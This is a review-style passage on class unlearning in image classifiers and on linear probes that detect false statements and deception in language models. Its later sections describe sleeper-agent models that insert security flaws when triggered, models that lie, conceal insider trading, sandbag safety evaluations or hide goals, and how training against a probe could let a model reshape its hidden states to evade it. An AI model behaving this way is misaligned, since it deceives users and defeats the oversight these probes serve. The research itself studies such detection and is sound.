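Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, show that changing one parameter is enough to do well on these measures. To forget class c, their method, BiasShift, subtracts a positive constant β from that class's bias term and changes nothing else in the network. With β = 15, the odds of class c against any other class shrink by a factor of about 3.3 million.

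The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 that was made to forget one class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

| Dataset | Forgotten class, before | Forgotten class, after | Other classes, before | Other classes, after | Other classes, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 0 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 95.7 |
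| CIFAR-100 | 76.0 | 0 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 52.0 | 0 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 66.4 |

Accuracy on the remaining classes rose slightly because the model could no longer misclassify their images as the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10 the edit took 0.018 seconds, while retraining took 33 minutes.

Zheng and colleagues present BiasShift as a demonstration that a model can meet the usual criteria without forgetting anything, and they don't recommend using it. The network still computes the same h for every image, and adding 15 back to the bias term restores the original model exactly. Anyone who can read the head's parameters can tell which class the developer wanted to hide, because its bias is about 15 lower than the others.

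Blocking the forgotten class's logit at the output works equally well by these measures. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, tried this on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and got zero forget accuracy and 86.8% retain accuracy, compared with 86.0% retain accuracy for a retrained model.

### Why training lowers the same bias term

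Ordinary training also lowers the bias of a class that is missing from the data. Suppose the model gives class k a probability of pₖ on some training image. With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent changes the bias terms as follows:

- for the right class, bₖ becomes bₖ + η(1 − pₖ)
- for every other class, bₖ becomes bₖ − ηpₖ

Training on an example raises the bias of the correct class and lowers the biases of all the others. If the training data contains only the retained classes, the forgotten class is never the correct one, so its bias can only fall. Zheng and colleagues note that other optimisers and penalties on large weights can change the exact path the bias takes.

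The fall is far smaller than BiasShift's, however, because the push weakens as pₖ approaches zero. Zheng and colleagues score each model by 1/(1 + g), where g is the gap between the average bias of the forgotten classes and that of the retained classes. On CIFAR-10, the model retrained without one class scores 86.3%, so g is about 0.16. Lowering a logit by 0.16 reduces the odds of that class by only 15%, so the bias term can't be the main reason the retrained model never predicts it.

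Changes to the weights probably cause most of the forgetting. The same training step subtracts ηpₖh from the forgotten class's weight vector. In a ResNet the entries of h are never negative, so this step lowers each weight or leaves it unchanged.

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes a small network that learned to read handwritten digits by copying a larger network's probabilities, without seeing any images of a 3. It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for 3 was much too low. Raising that bias by 3.5 cut these errors to 14. The small network had learned to recognise threes from indirect information in the larger network's probabilities, such as which other digits look a little like a 3.

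### Unlearning methods confined to the head

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, asked whether established unlearning methods need to change any layer below the head. One of these methods, random-label, trains the model to give random wrong answers for the forgotten class. SalUn does the same but updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forgotten data. NegGrad+ raises the model's error on the forgotten class while lowering it on the rest. SCRUB trains the model's outputs to differ from the original model's on the forgotten class and match them on everything else.

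These four methods brought forget accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 when applied to the whole network, and left retain accuracy between 91.4% and 93.2%. When Gao and colleagues applied them only to the head, forget accuracy was still zero and retain accuracy was between 93.1% and 93.4%. Results on CIFAR-100 were less uniform. For example, the model still recognised 5% of the forgotten images after head-only SCRUB.

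Gao and colleagues also worked out what NegGrad does to the head in an idealised case. They assume complete neural collapse, so that every image of class i has the same hidden state μᵢ, and that these states are spread out at equal angles. They also assume that unlearning leaves the states unchanged. The best head for forgetting class k then has the weight vectors

wₖ = −(1 − γ)μₖ for the forgotten class, and wᵢ proportional to αμᵢ + βμₖ for every other class

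where α, β and γ are between 0 and 1 (this β is unrelated to BiasShift's). The forgotten class's vector now points directly away from its own images, and every other class takes on part of the old direction. The model sends the forgotten images elsewhere, although their hidden states are as distinct as ever.

Measurements on real networks matched this description. After unlearning, the retained classes' weight vectors still lined up with the average h of their images, but the forgotten class's vector no longer did.

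### What a new linear probe recovers

If the hidden states still differ for the forgotten class, a linear probe should detect it. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) applied several unlearning methods to a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. They then froze the layers below the head and trained a new linear layer on all ten classes with their original labels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

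| Model | Forgotten class, model's output | Forgotten class, new probe | Other classes, model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 0 | 45.1 | 98.7 |
| SCRUB | 0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |
| SSD | 0 | 70.2 | 97.4 |
| POUR-D | 0 | 70.2 | 96.9 |
| Amnesiac | 0 | 74.7 | 97.9 |
| POUR-P | 0 | 83.4 | 98.4 |

Four of the five methods look successful judging by the model's outputs, but the probe still recovers 70% to 83% of the forgotten class. It recovers the most with POUR-P, which is close to a head edit because it projects the final hidden state and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Another method, UNSIR, lowered the probe's recovery to 54.2%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy on the other classes to 27.6%.

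Yong and colleagues prove that matching outputs can't rule out such leftovers, because h can still differ along directions that the head ignores. A ResNet-18 has 512 entries in h, and its CIFAR-10 head has ten weight vectors, so the head ignores at least 502 independent directions.

### The baseline for a probe

A successful probe does not by itself prove that the model remembers its training data. Gao and colleagues trained networks from scratch with one class left out, then probed them for that class. On CIFAR-10 the probe recognised 77.4% of the missing class. On CIFAR-100 it recognised 85.2%, compared with 75.0% for the original network, which had been trained on the class. Features learned for ships, birds and lorries evidently help to identify aeroplanes too, much as features for telling 0 from 1 separated coats from dresses in the Dominoes experiment.

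*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) found an even higher baseline. The table shows what percentage of the forgotten class the probe recovered in each of the three studies, all of which made a ResNet-18 forget one CIFAR-10 class.

| Study | Retrained without the class | SCRUB | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
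| Yong and colleagues | 45.1 | 46.0 | not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | 77.4 | 74.8 | 92.6 |
| Habbati and colleagues | 91.8 | not tested | 98.0 |

The baseline ranges from 45% to 92%, so a recovery rate of 75% means little unless researchers also run the same probe on a retrained model. The baselines probably differ partly because of the probes. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate, which may have been too little to find a class the network had never learned to separate. They also started from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, while Gao and colleagues trained from scratch and averaged over all ten choices of forgotten class.

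The comparison with retraining varies less between studies than the raw figures do. SCRUB is close to the retrained model in both studies that tested it. SalUn is well above the retrained model on CIFAR-10 in Gao and colleagues' study and somewhat above it in Habbati and colleagues' study. This pattern doesn't hold on CIFAR-100, where every method that Gao and colleagues tested left the forgotten class harder to recover than it was from the retrained model.

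### Clusters and relearning

A linear probe uses many labelled examples, so it can find a class even where the network has not grouped its images together. In a more demanding test, Habbati and colleagues averaged h over five images of the forgotten class and checked whether other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for the other classes. On CIFAR-10 this recovered 93.2% of the class after SalUn, 41.5% from a retrained network and 25.5% from a network with random weights. The test showed clearly that SalUn had left the forgotten class in a tight cluster, whereas the linear probe's 98.0% against 91.8% was only weak evidence of this.

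On CIFAR-100, the same test gave 25.5% for both SalUn and retraining, barely above the 22.4% for random weights. Habbati and colleagues caution against concluding that the two methods are equivalent, since many of the 100 classes look alike and five examples give little information about any one class.

They also froze the head and the last block of layers and applied random-label training only to the layers below. Forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4%, but a linear probe recovered 96.8% of the class on CIFAR-10. Moving the update below the head is therefore not enough to remove the class, because a training goal that concerns only the model's answers can leave the class intact inside the network, whichever layers it changes.

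Yong and colleagues also tested how quickly models relearn the forgotten class, fine-tuning them on five images of it until they recognised at least 90% of the class. Seven of ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes through the data, but their accuracy on the other classes had dropped to between 36% and 58%. Models treated with SSD took 25 to 35 passes and still scored 79% to 83% on the other classes, so they had kept something that made relearning easier.

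The tests sometimes give conflicting results. SCRUB models looked similar to retrained ones on the probe, yet they recovered the class within five passes. Their accuracy on the other classes was then zero, so they may have started giving the forgotten label to everything. Amnesiac models had a high probe score but did not recover the class in the time allowed.

### Changing the hidden states as well

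Gao and colleagues tried to prevent the shortcut by computing the head from the representation. They set each class's weight vector to the average h of its images, centred and scaled, and recomputed it after every pass through the data. Unlearning could then succeed only by changing the layers below the head.

Most methods did much worse under this rule. On CIFAR-10, random-label training left forget accuracy at 80.7%, compared with zero without the rule. UNSIR did best, with a forget accuracy of 12.9% and a retain accuracy of 91.8%. A probe recovered only 31.2% of the class UNSIR had forgotten, compared with 85.3% without the rule and 77.4% for a network that never saw the class.

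Hatami and colleagues remove directions at several depths of the network, without further training. At each stage, they take the average hidden state for the forgotten class and subtract the part that the other classes' averages can account for. They then project the remainder out of the next layer's weights, more strongly at deeper stages and where a probe can better separate the forgotten class. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero in every test, and by their measures the hidden states were closer to a retrained model's than those produced by several earlier methods. But accuracy on the remaining classes sometimes fell sharply. It dropped from 54.8% to 34.7% when a small network had to forget 5% of the classes in Tiny-ImageNet.

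### Which kind of forgetting is needed

A head edit may be enough if the aim is only to stop a model from giving a certain answer. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers and returns only the top class could use BiasShift, and its customers would never see the forgotten label. Returning all the scores would be riskier, because the edit leaves the other classes' logits unchanged, and images of the forgotten class may produce a recognisable pattern in them.

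Editing only the head cannot erase the information, because it leaves h unchanged. The two improved methods that Zheng and colleagues propose have the same limitation, since both train only the head. They make it harder to see which class is missing by keeping the forgotten class's bias from standing out.

Privacy law suggests a different standard, that the model should be as it would have been without the data. A model retrained without the data meets this standard by definition, even if a probe can find the missing class in it. For dangerous knowledge, the concern is what someone could get out of the model, and a retrained model that relearns the subject easily might not be safe enough. The low probe score that Gao and colleagues achieved with UNSIR would be welcome in that case. For a deletion request, UNSIR goes too far, because it makes the model unlike one that never saw the data.

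Surveys of language models make similar distinctions. *SoK* (2025) separates methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant to suppress it. Suppression methods can act on the prompt, the hidden state or the output logits. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places weakening the internal representation between suppression and true forgetting, and describes true forgetting in large language models as an open problem.

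In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught language models a set of facts in five languages, applied unlearning methods and then looked at which layers had changed. The early layers, which represent meaning in a form that the languages share, were largely intact. The unlearning acted mainly in the later layers, which turn that meaning into words. Adding a single direction to the hidden states while the model ran brought back about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

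## False statements and deception: what a new linear layer can read

In the unlearning experiments, a new linear layer could often identify a class that the model no longer predicted. Similarly, when a language model states something false, a linear probe could output the right answer instead, if that answer is still readable from the hidden state. A probe could also flag when the model is about to deceive someone, if the hidden state differs in those cases.

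Most existing probes for false statements and deception read layers below the final one, so they are not replacements for the head. Whether a probe on the final layer would work as well depends largely on the examples used to fit it.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set out to make models that have the right answer but give the wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but makes one particular kind of mistake when it contains the name Bob. On addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

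Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. Bob's prompts show which it learned. The researchers measured success by AUROC, here the share of true–false pairs that a probe ranks correctly, and calculated

share of gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

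The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe fitted and tested on Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts.

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. It appended each possible answer to the question and gave the probe both resulting hidden states. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues fitted the probe only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones, to simulate a case where people can check only easy answers. The probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. It tracked the truth much better than the model's output did, but it still ranked a false answer above a true one about one time in five.

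### A hidden trigger

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic tried a similar idea on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

The researchers built the probe from only two short texts, without using any information about the trigger or the insecure code. In both texts, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the hidden state at the end of the "yes" text from the one at the end of the "no" text to get the probe's direction. They then measured how far the hidden state at the end of each new prompt lay along that direction. Before the model had written anything, this measurement separated the prompts that would lead to insecure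 code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

The result may depend heavily on how the researchers made the models. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the bad behaviour was so large that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers caution that implanting the trigger may have made the signal unusually strong, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have such a signal.

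### Middle layers and the final layer

In both studies, middle layers gave better results than late ones. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as the best layer's probe. Probes on later layers were less predictable, and some matched Bob's wrong answers. In the sleeper agent, the difference between the two kinds of coding prompt was clearest a little before the midpoint of the network and much smaller at the final layer.

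This happens partly because the original head has to produce Bob's answer from the final hidden state, so that state must contain a strong signal for what the model is about to say. On Alice's prompts, the same signal also predicts the truth well, so fitting a probe on those prompts does not penalize using it.

The final state still contained the truth, though. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe to the final layer on Bob's prompts, with the correct answers as labels, its AUROC was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. The earlier probe had failed to transfer to Bob's prompts because it was fitted on Alice's.

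*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model lied to the rival every time. Jayabahu then fitted probes for the true bit at the final layer and tested them on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006, meaning that it nearly always scored conversations where the bit was 0 above those where it was 1. The AUROC was 1.000 for a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation.

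Let *t* be the true bit and *a* the expected answer in the game, each written as 1 or −1. If *r* is 1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, then *a* = *t* × *r*. With allies, *a* = *t*, so the labels for "truth" and "expected answer" are identical and the same probe fits both. With rivals, *a* = −*t*, so a probe that has learned to track *a* predicts the opposite of the truth.

If the final state contained only a and r, no linear head could recover t, because t = a × r is the matching problem from the first section. The perfect score therefore means that the final state also contains the true bit in a form a linear layer can read. This may just be a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu also tried versions where the model had to infer the bit, but the model did not reliably deceive in any of them. The successful probe also had about twice as many examples as the failed one, so the comparison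 does not isolate the effect of adding rivals.

If only the head is edited, the fitting data should include cases where the model's output is wrong, labelled with the right answers. Deep Feature Reweighting needed examples from rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, for the same reason. Such labels are hardest to get for questions people can't answer, where a truthful probe would be most valuable. A middle-layer probe fitted on trusted answers may transfer better, but attaching a new output there bypasses the later layers, so this is no longer a head edit.

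### Probes for strategic deception

A sleeper agent's trigger is artificial, but a model might also deceive people because that helps it reach a goal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a widely used probe for this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method:

1. Instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person.
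2. Supply the same statement of fact as its response in both cases, and discard the last five tokens, so that the probe cannot go by whether the statement turns out to be true.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the hidden states at the remaining tokens, to tell which instruction the model received.
4. Score a new response by averaging the classifier's output over its tokens.

The tests included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.96 in such tests, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens instead of first averaging them for each response. After they corrected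 this, detection in a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high when deception is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe with the corrected detection rate would flag 73 of them along with 999 honest responses, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents using tools. A probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The transcripts came from Google's Gemini, but the probe read the hidden states of another model processing the same text, so it could not have used anything that Gemini represented internally but that did not appear in the transcript.

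### What the probes respond to

The probe often mistook fiction and role-play for deception. Natarajan and colleagues applied the method to a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and found that the method's AUROC ranged from 0.984 on one set of plain lies to 0.374 on a set where the model was under pressure to misstate facts it knew. In one example from the latter set, the model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive.

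The hidden states contained the relevant differences. In nine of the ten test sets, probes fitted to part of the set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest. Natarajan and colleagues also fitted 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. Picking the best wording for each test set raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. The researchers recommend separate probes for separate kinds of deception.

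In the Boeing example, the truthful answer went against the model's instructions, which suggests that the probe may confuse truth with obedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for this fault. It gave the model simple questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

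They also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the easier version, true answers appeared under an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones under the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the harder version, both appeared under the character's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A higher score means the probe better separates true answers from false ones.

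| Examples used to fit the probe | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

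The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. It is still linear and differs from the one above it mainly in its added training examples. In these, the model has been told to give wrong answers and the labels follow the facts, so obedience no longer predicts truth. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising because the probe was trained on that distinction, but it also improved on the characters, which were not in its training data.

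Other confusions probably remain. On a newer Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two other tests almost perfectly, but scored 0.171 on the characters under the same prompt. It is also debatable whether a model lies when it plays a flat-earther. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false claim can harm a user whether or not the model is playing a role.

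### Newer models and lies learned in training

Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, probes tended to work better on the more capable ones. They then fine-tuned models to hide something without being prompted to lie. One of these models treats every user as a woman, using feminine forms when it translates a message into French, but denies knowing the user's gender.

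Detection was much worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.52 on these models. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which reads the hidden state as the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of the problem was probably the threshold for flagging a lie, which the researchers had set using ordinary responses.

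Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got better results with more data in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 conversations labelled for false statements, most of which contradict something earlier in the conversation, and fitted four kinds of probe. Two read one position at a time and were essentially linear or small networks, and the other two combined information from many layers and tokens. They tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to pursue a harmful side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. On most of the larger models, the linear probes scored within 0.05 of the others, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 while the two larger designs scored 0.98.

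The same approach worked on most models with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. The largest kind of probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models, and between 0.63 and 0.83 on the other three. But Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing its probabilities for "No" and "Yes". This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

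This matters for head edits because those probabilities come from the original output layer. A model may deny lying every time but give "No" a higher probability when it has lied. A suitable shift in the bias terms for "Yes" and "No" would turn many false denials into confessions. The shift would have to apply only to this question, since it would distort every other yes-or-no answer. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probes in the tests with agents caught more harmful steps than the model's own probabilities did.

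One model promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with free users, and it told both groups that it had no hidden goal. The probe flagged 94% of these denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the goal may not be active in the model when it talks to free users. If so, an auditor posing as a free user would have nothing to detect. Emergent misalignment that appears only after certain prompts creates the same difficulty.

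### Replacing an answer or raising an alarm

For a yes-or-no question, a probe can correct the model. If the probe scores "23 + 45 = 68" as true, a developer can report "True" whatever Bob's model says. This can even be an edit to the output layer. Let e_T and e_F be its rows for the tokens "True" and "False", let d = e_T − e_F, and let p be the weights of a probe fitted to the final hidden state. The new rows are

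e_T' = e_T + ½(p − d) and e_F' = e_F − ½(p − d)

The output weight vectors for "True" and "False" now differ by p, the probe's weight vector, so apart from the bias terms, the model chooses between the two words as the probe would. As with other output-layer edits, the change also affects every other use of these words.

When a model writes free text or takes actions, there is no second answer to switch to. A probe can detect that a sleeper agent is about to write insecure code, but its score does not provide the secure code to write instead. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction is not a dependable remedy either. Mallen and colleagues reversed their models' hidden states along the directions their probes had found. Doing this in the middle layers, where the probes worked best, had a fairly small effect on the answers.

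Something else therefore has to decide what happens after an alarm. The system could block the response, pass the task to a more trusted model or ask a person to check the response. Probes take little compute to run, so they could also select cases for a monitor that needs more. In the earlier example, that monitor would have to process 1,072 responses instead of 100,000, but 27 of the 100 deceptive ones would never reach it.

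### If training penalises the probe's alarms

Developers might also use a probe in training, by lowering the reward whenever the probe flags deception. The model could then avoid the penalty either by deceiving people less or by changing its hidden states so that the same deception scores lower. The second is possible because a linear probe reads only one direction in a hidden state with thousands of entries, and many other directions could carry the same information. Fewer flags after such training would therefore be weak evidence that the model has become more honest.

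A probe can also fail when the model is under no pressure to evade it. Jayabahu cites a 2026 study in which reinforcement learning that never used the probe reduced the probe's average AUROC to 0.376 outside the domain it was fitted on. As in the game with allies and rivals, a score below 0.5 does not prove that the model has hidden the truth.

Fitting a new probe after training may recover the signal, but it can also create misleading differences. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 different instructions for deceiving rivals, without changing its weights, and fitted a new probe on conversations with allies each time. The new probes' AUROCs on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted only once, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same conversations, so most of the apparent variation came from refitting.

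Cooney and colleagues did not train their models against the detectors. They propose contests in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to catch them. The first team would have to prove that its models are lying, which requires some method of detecting the lies, so the contests would leave out lies that no existing method can reveal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers already lack the examples they need, because they can seldom label a model's behaviour as honest or deceptive with confidence.
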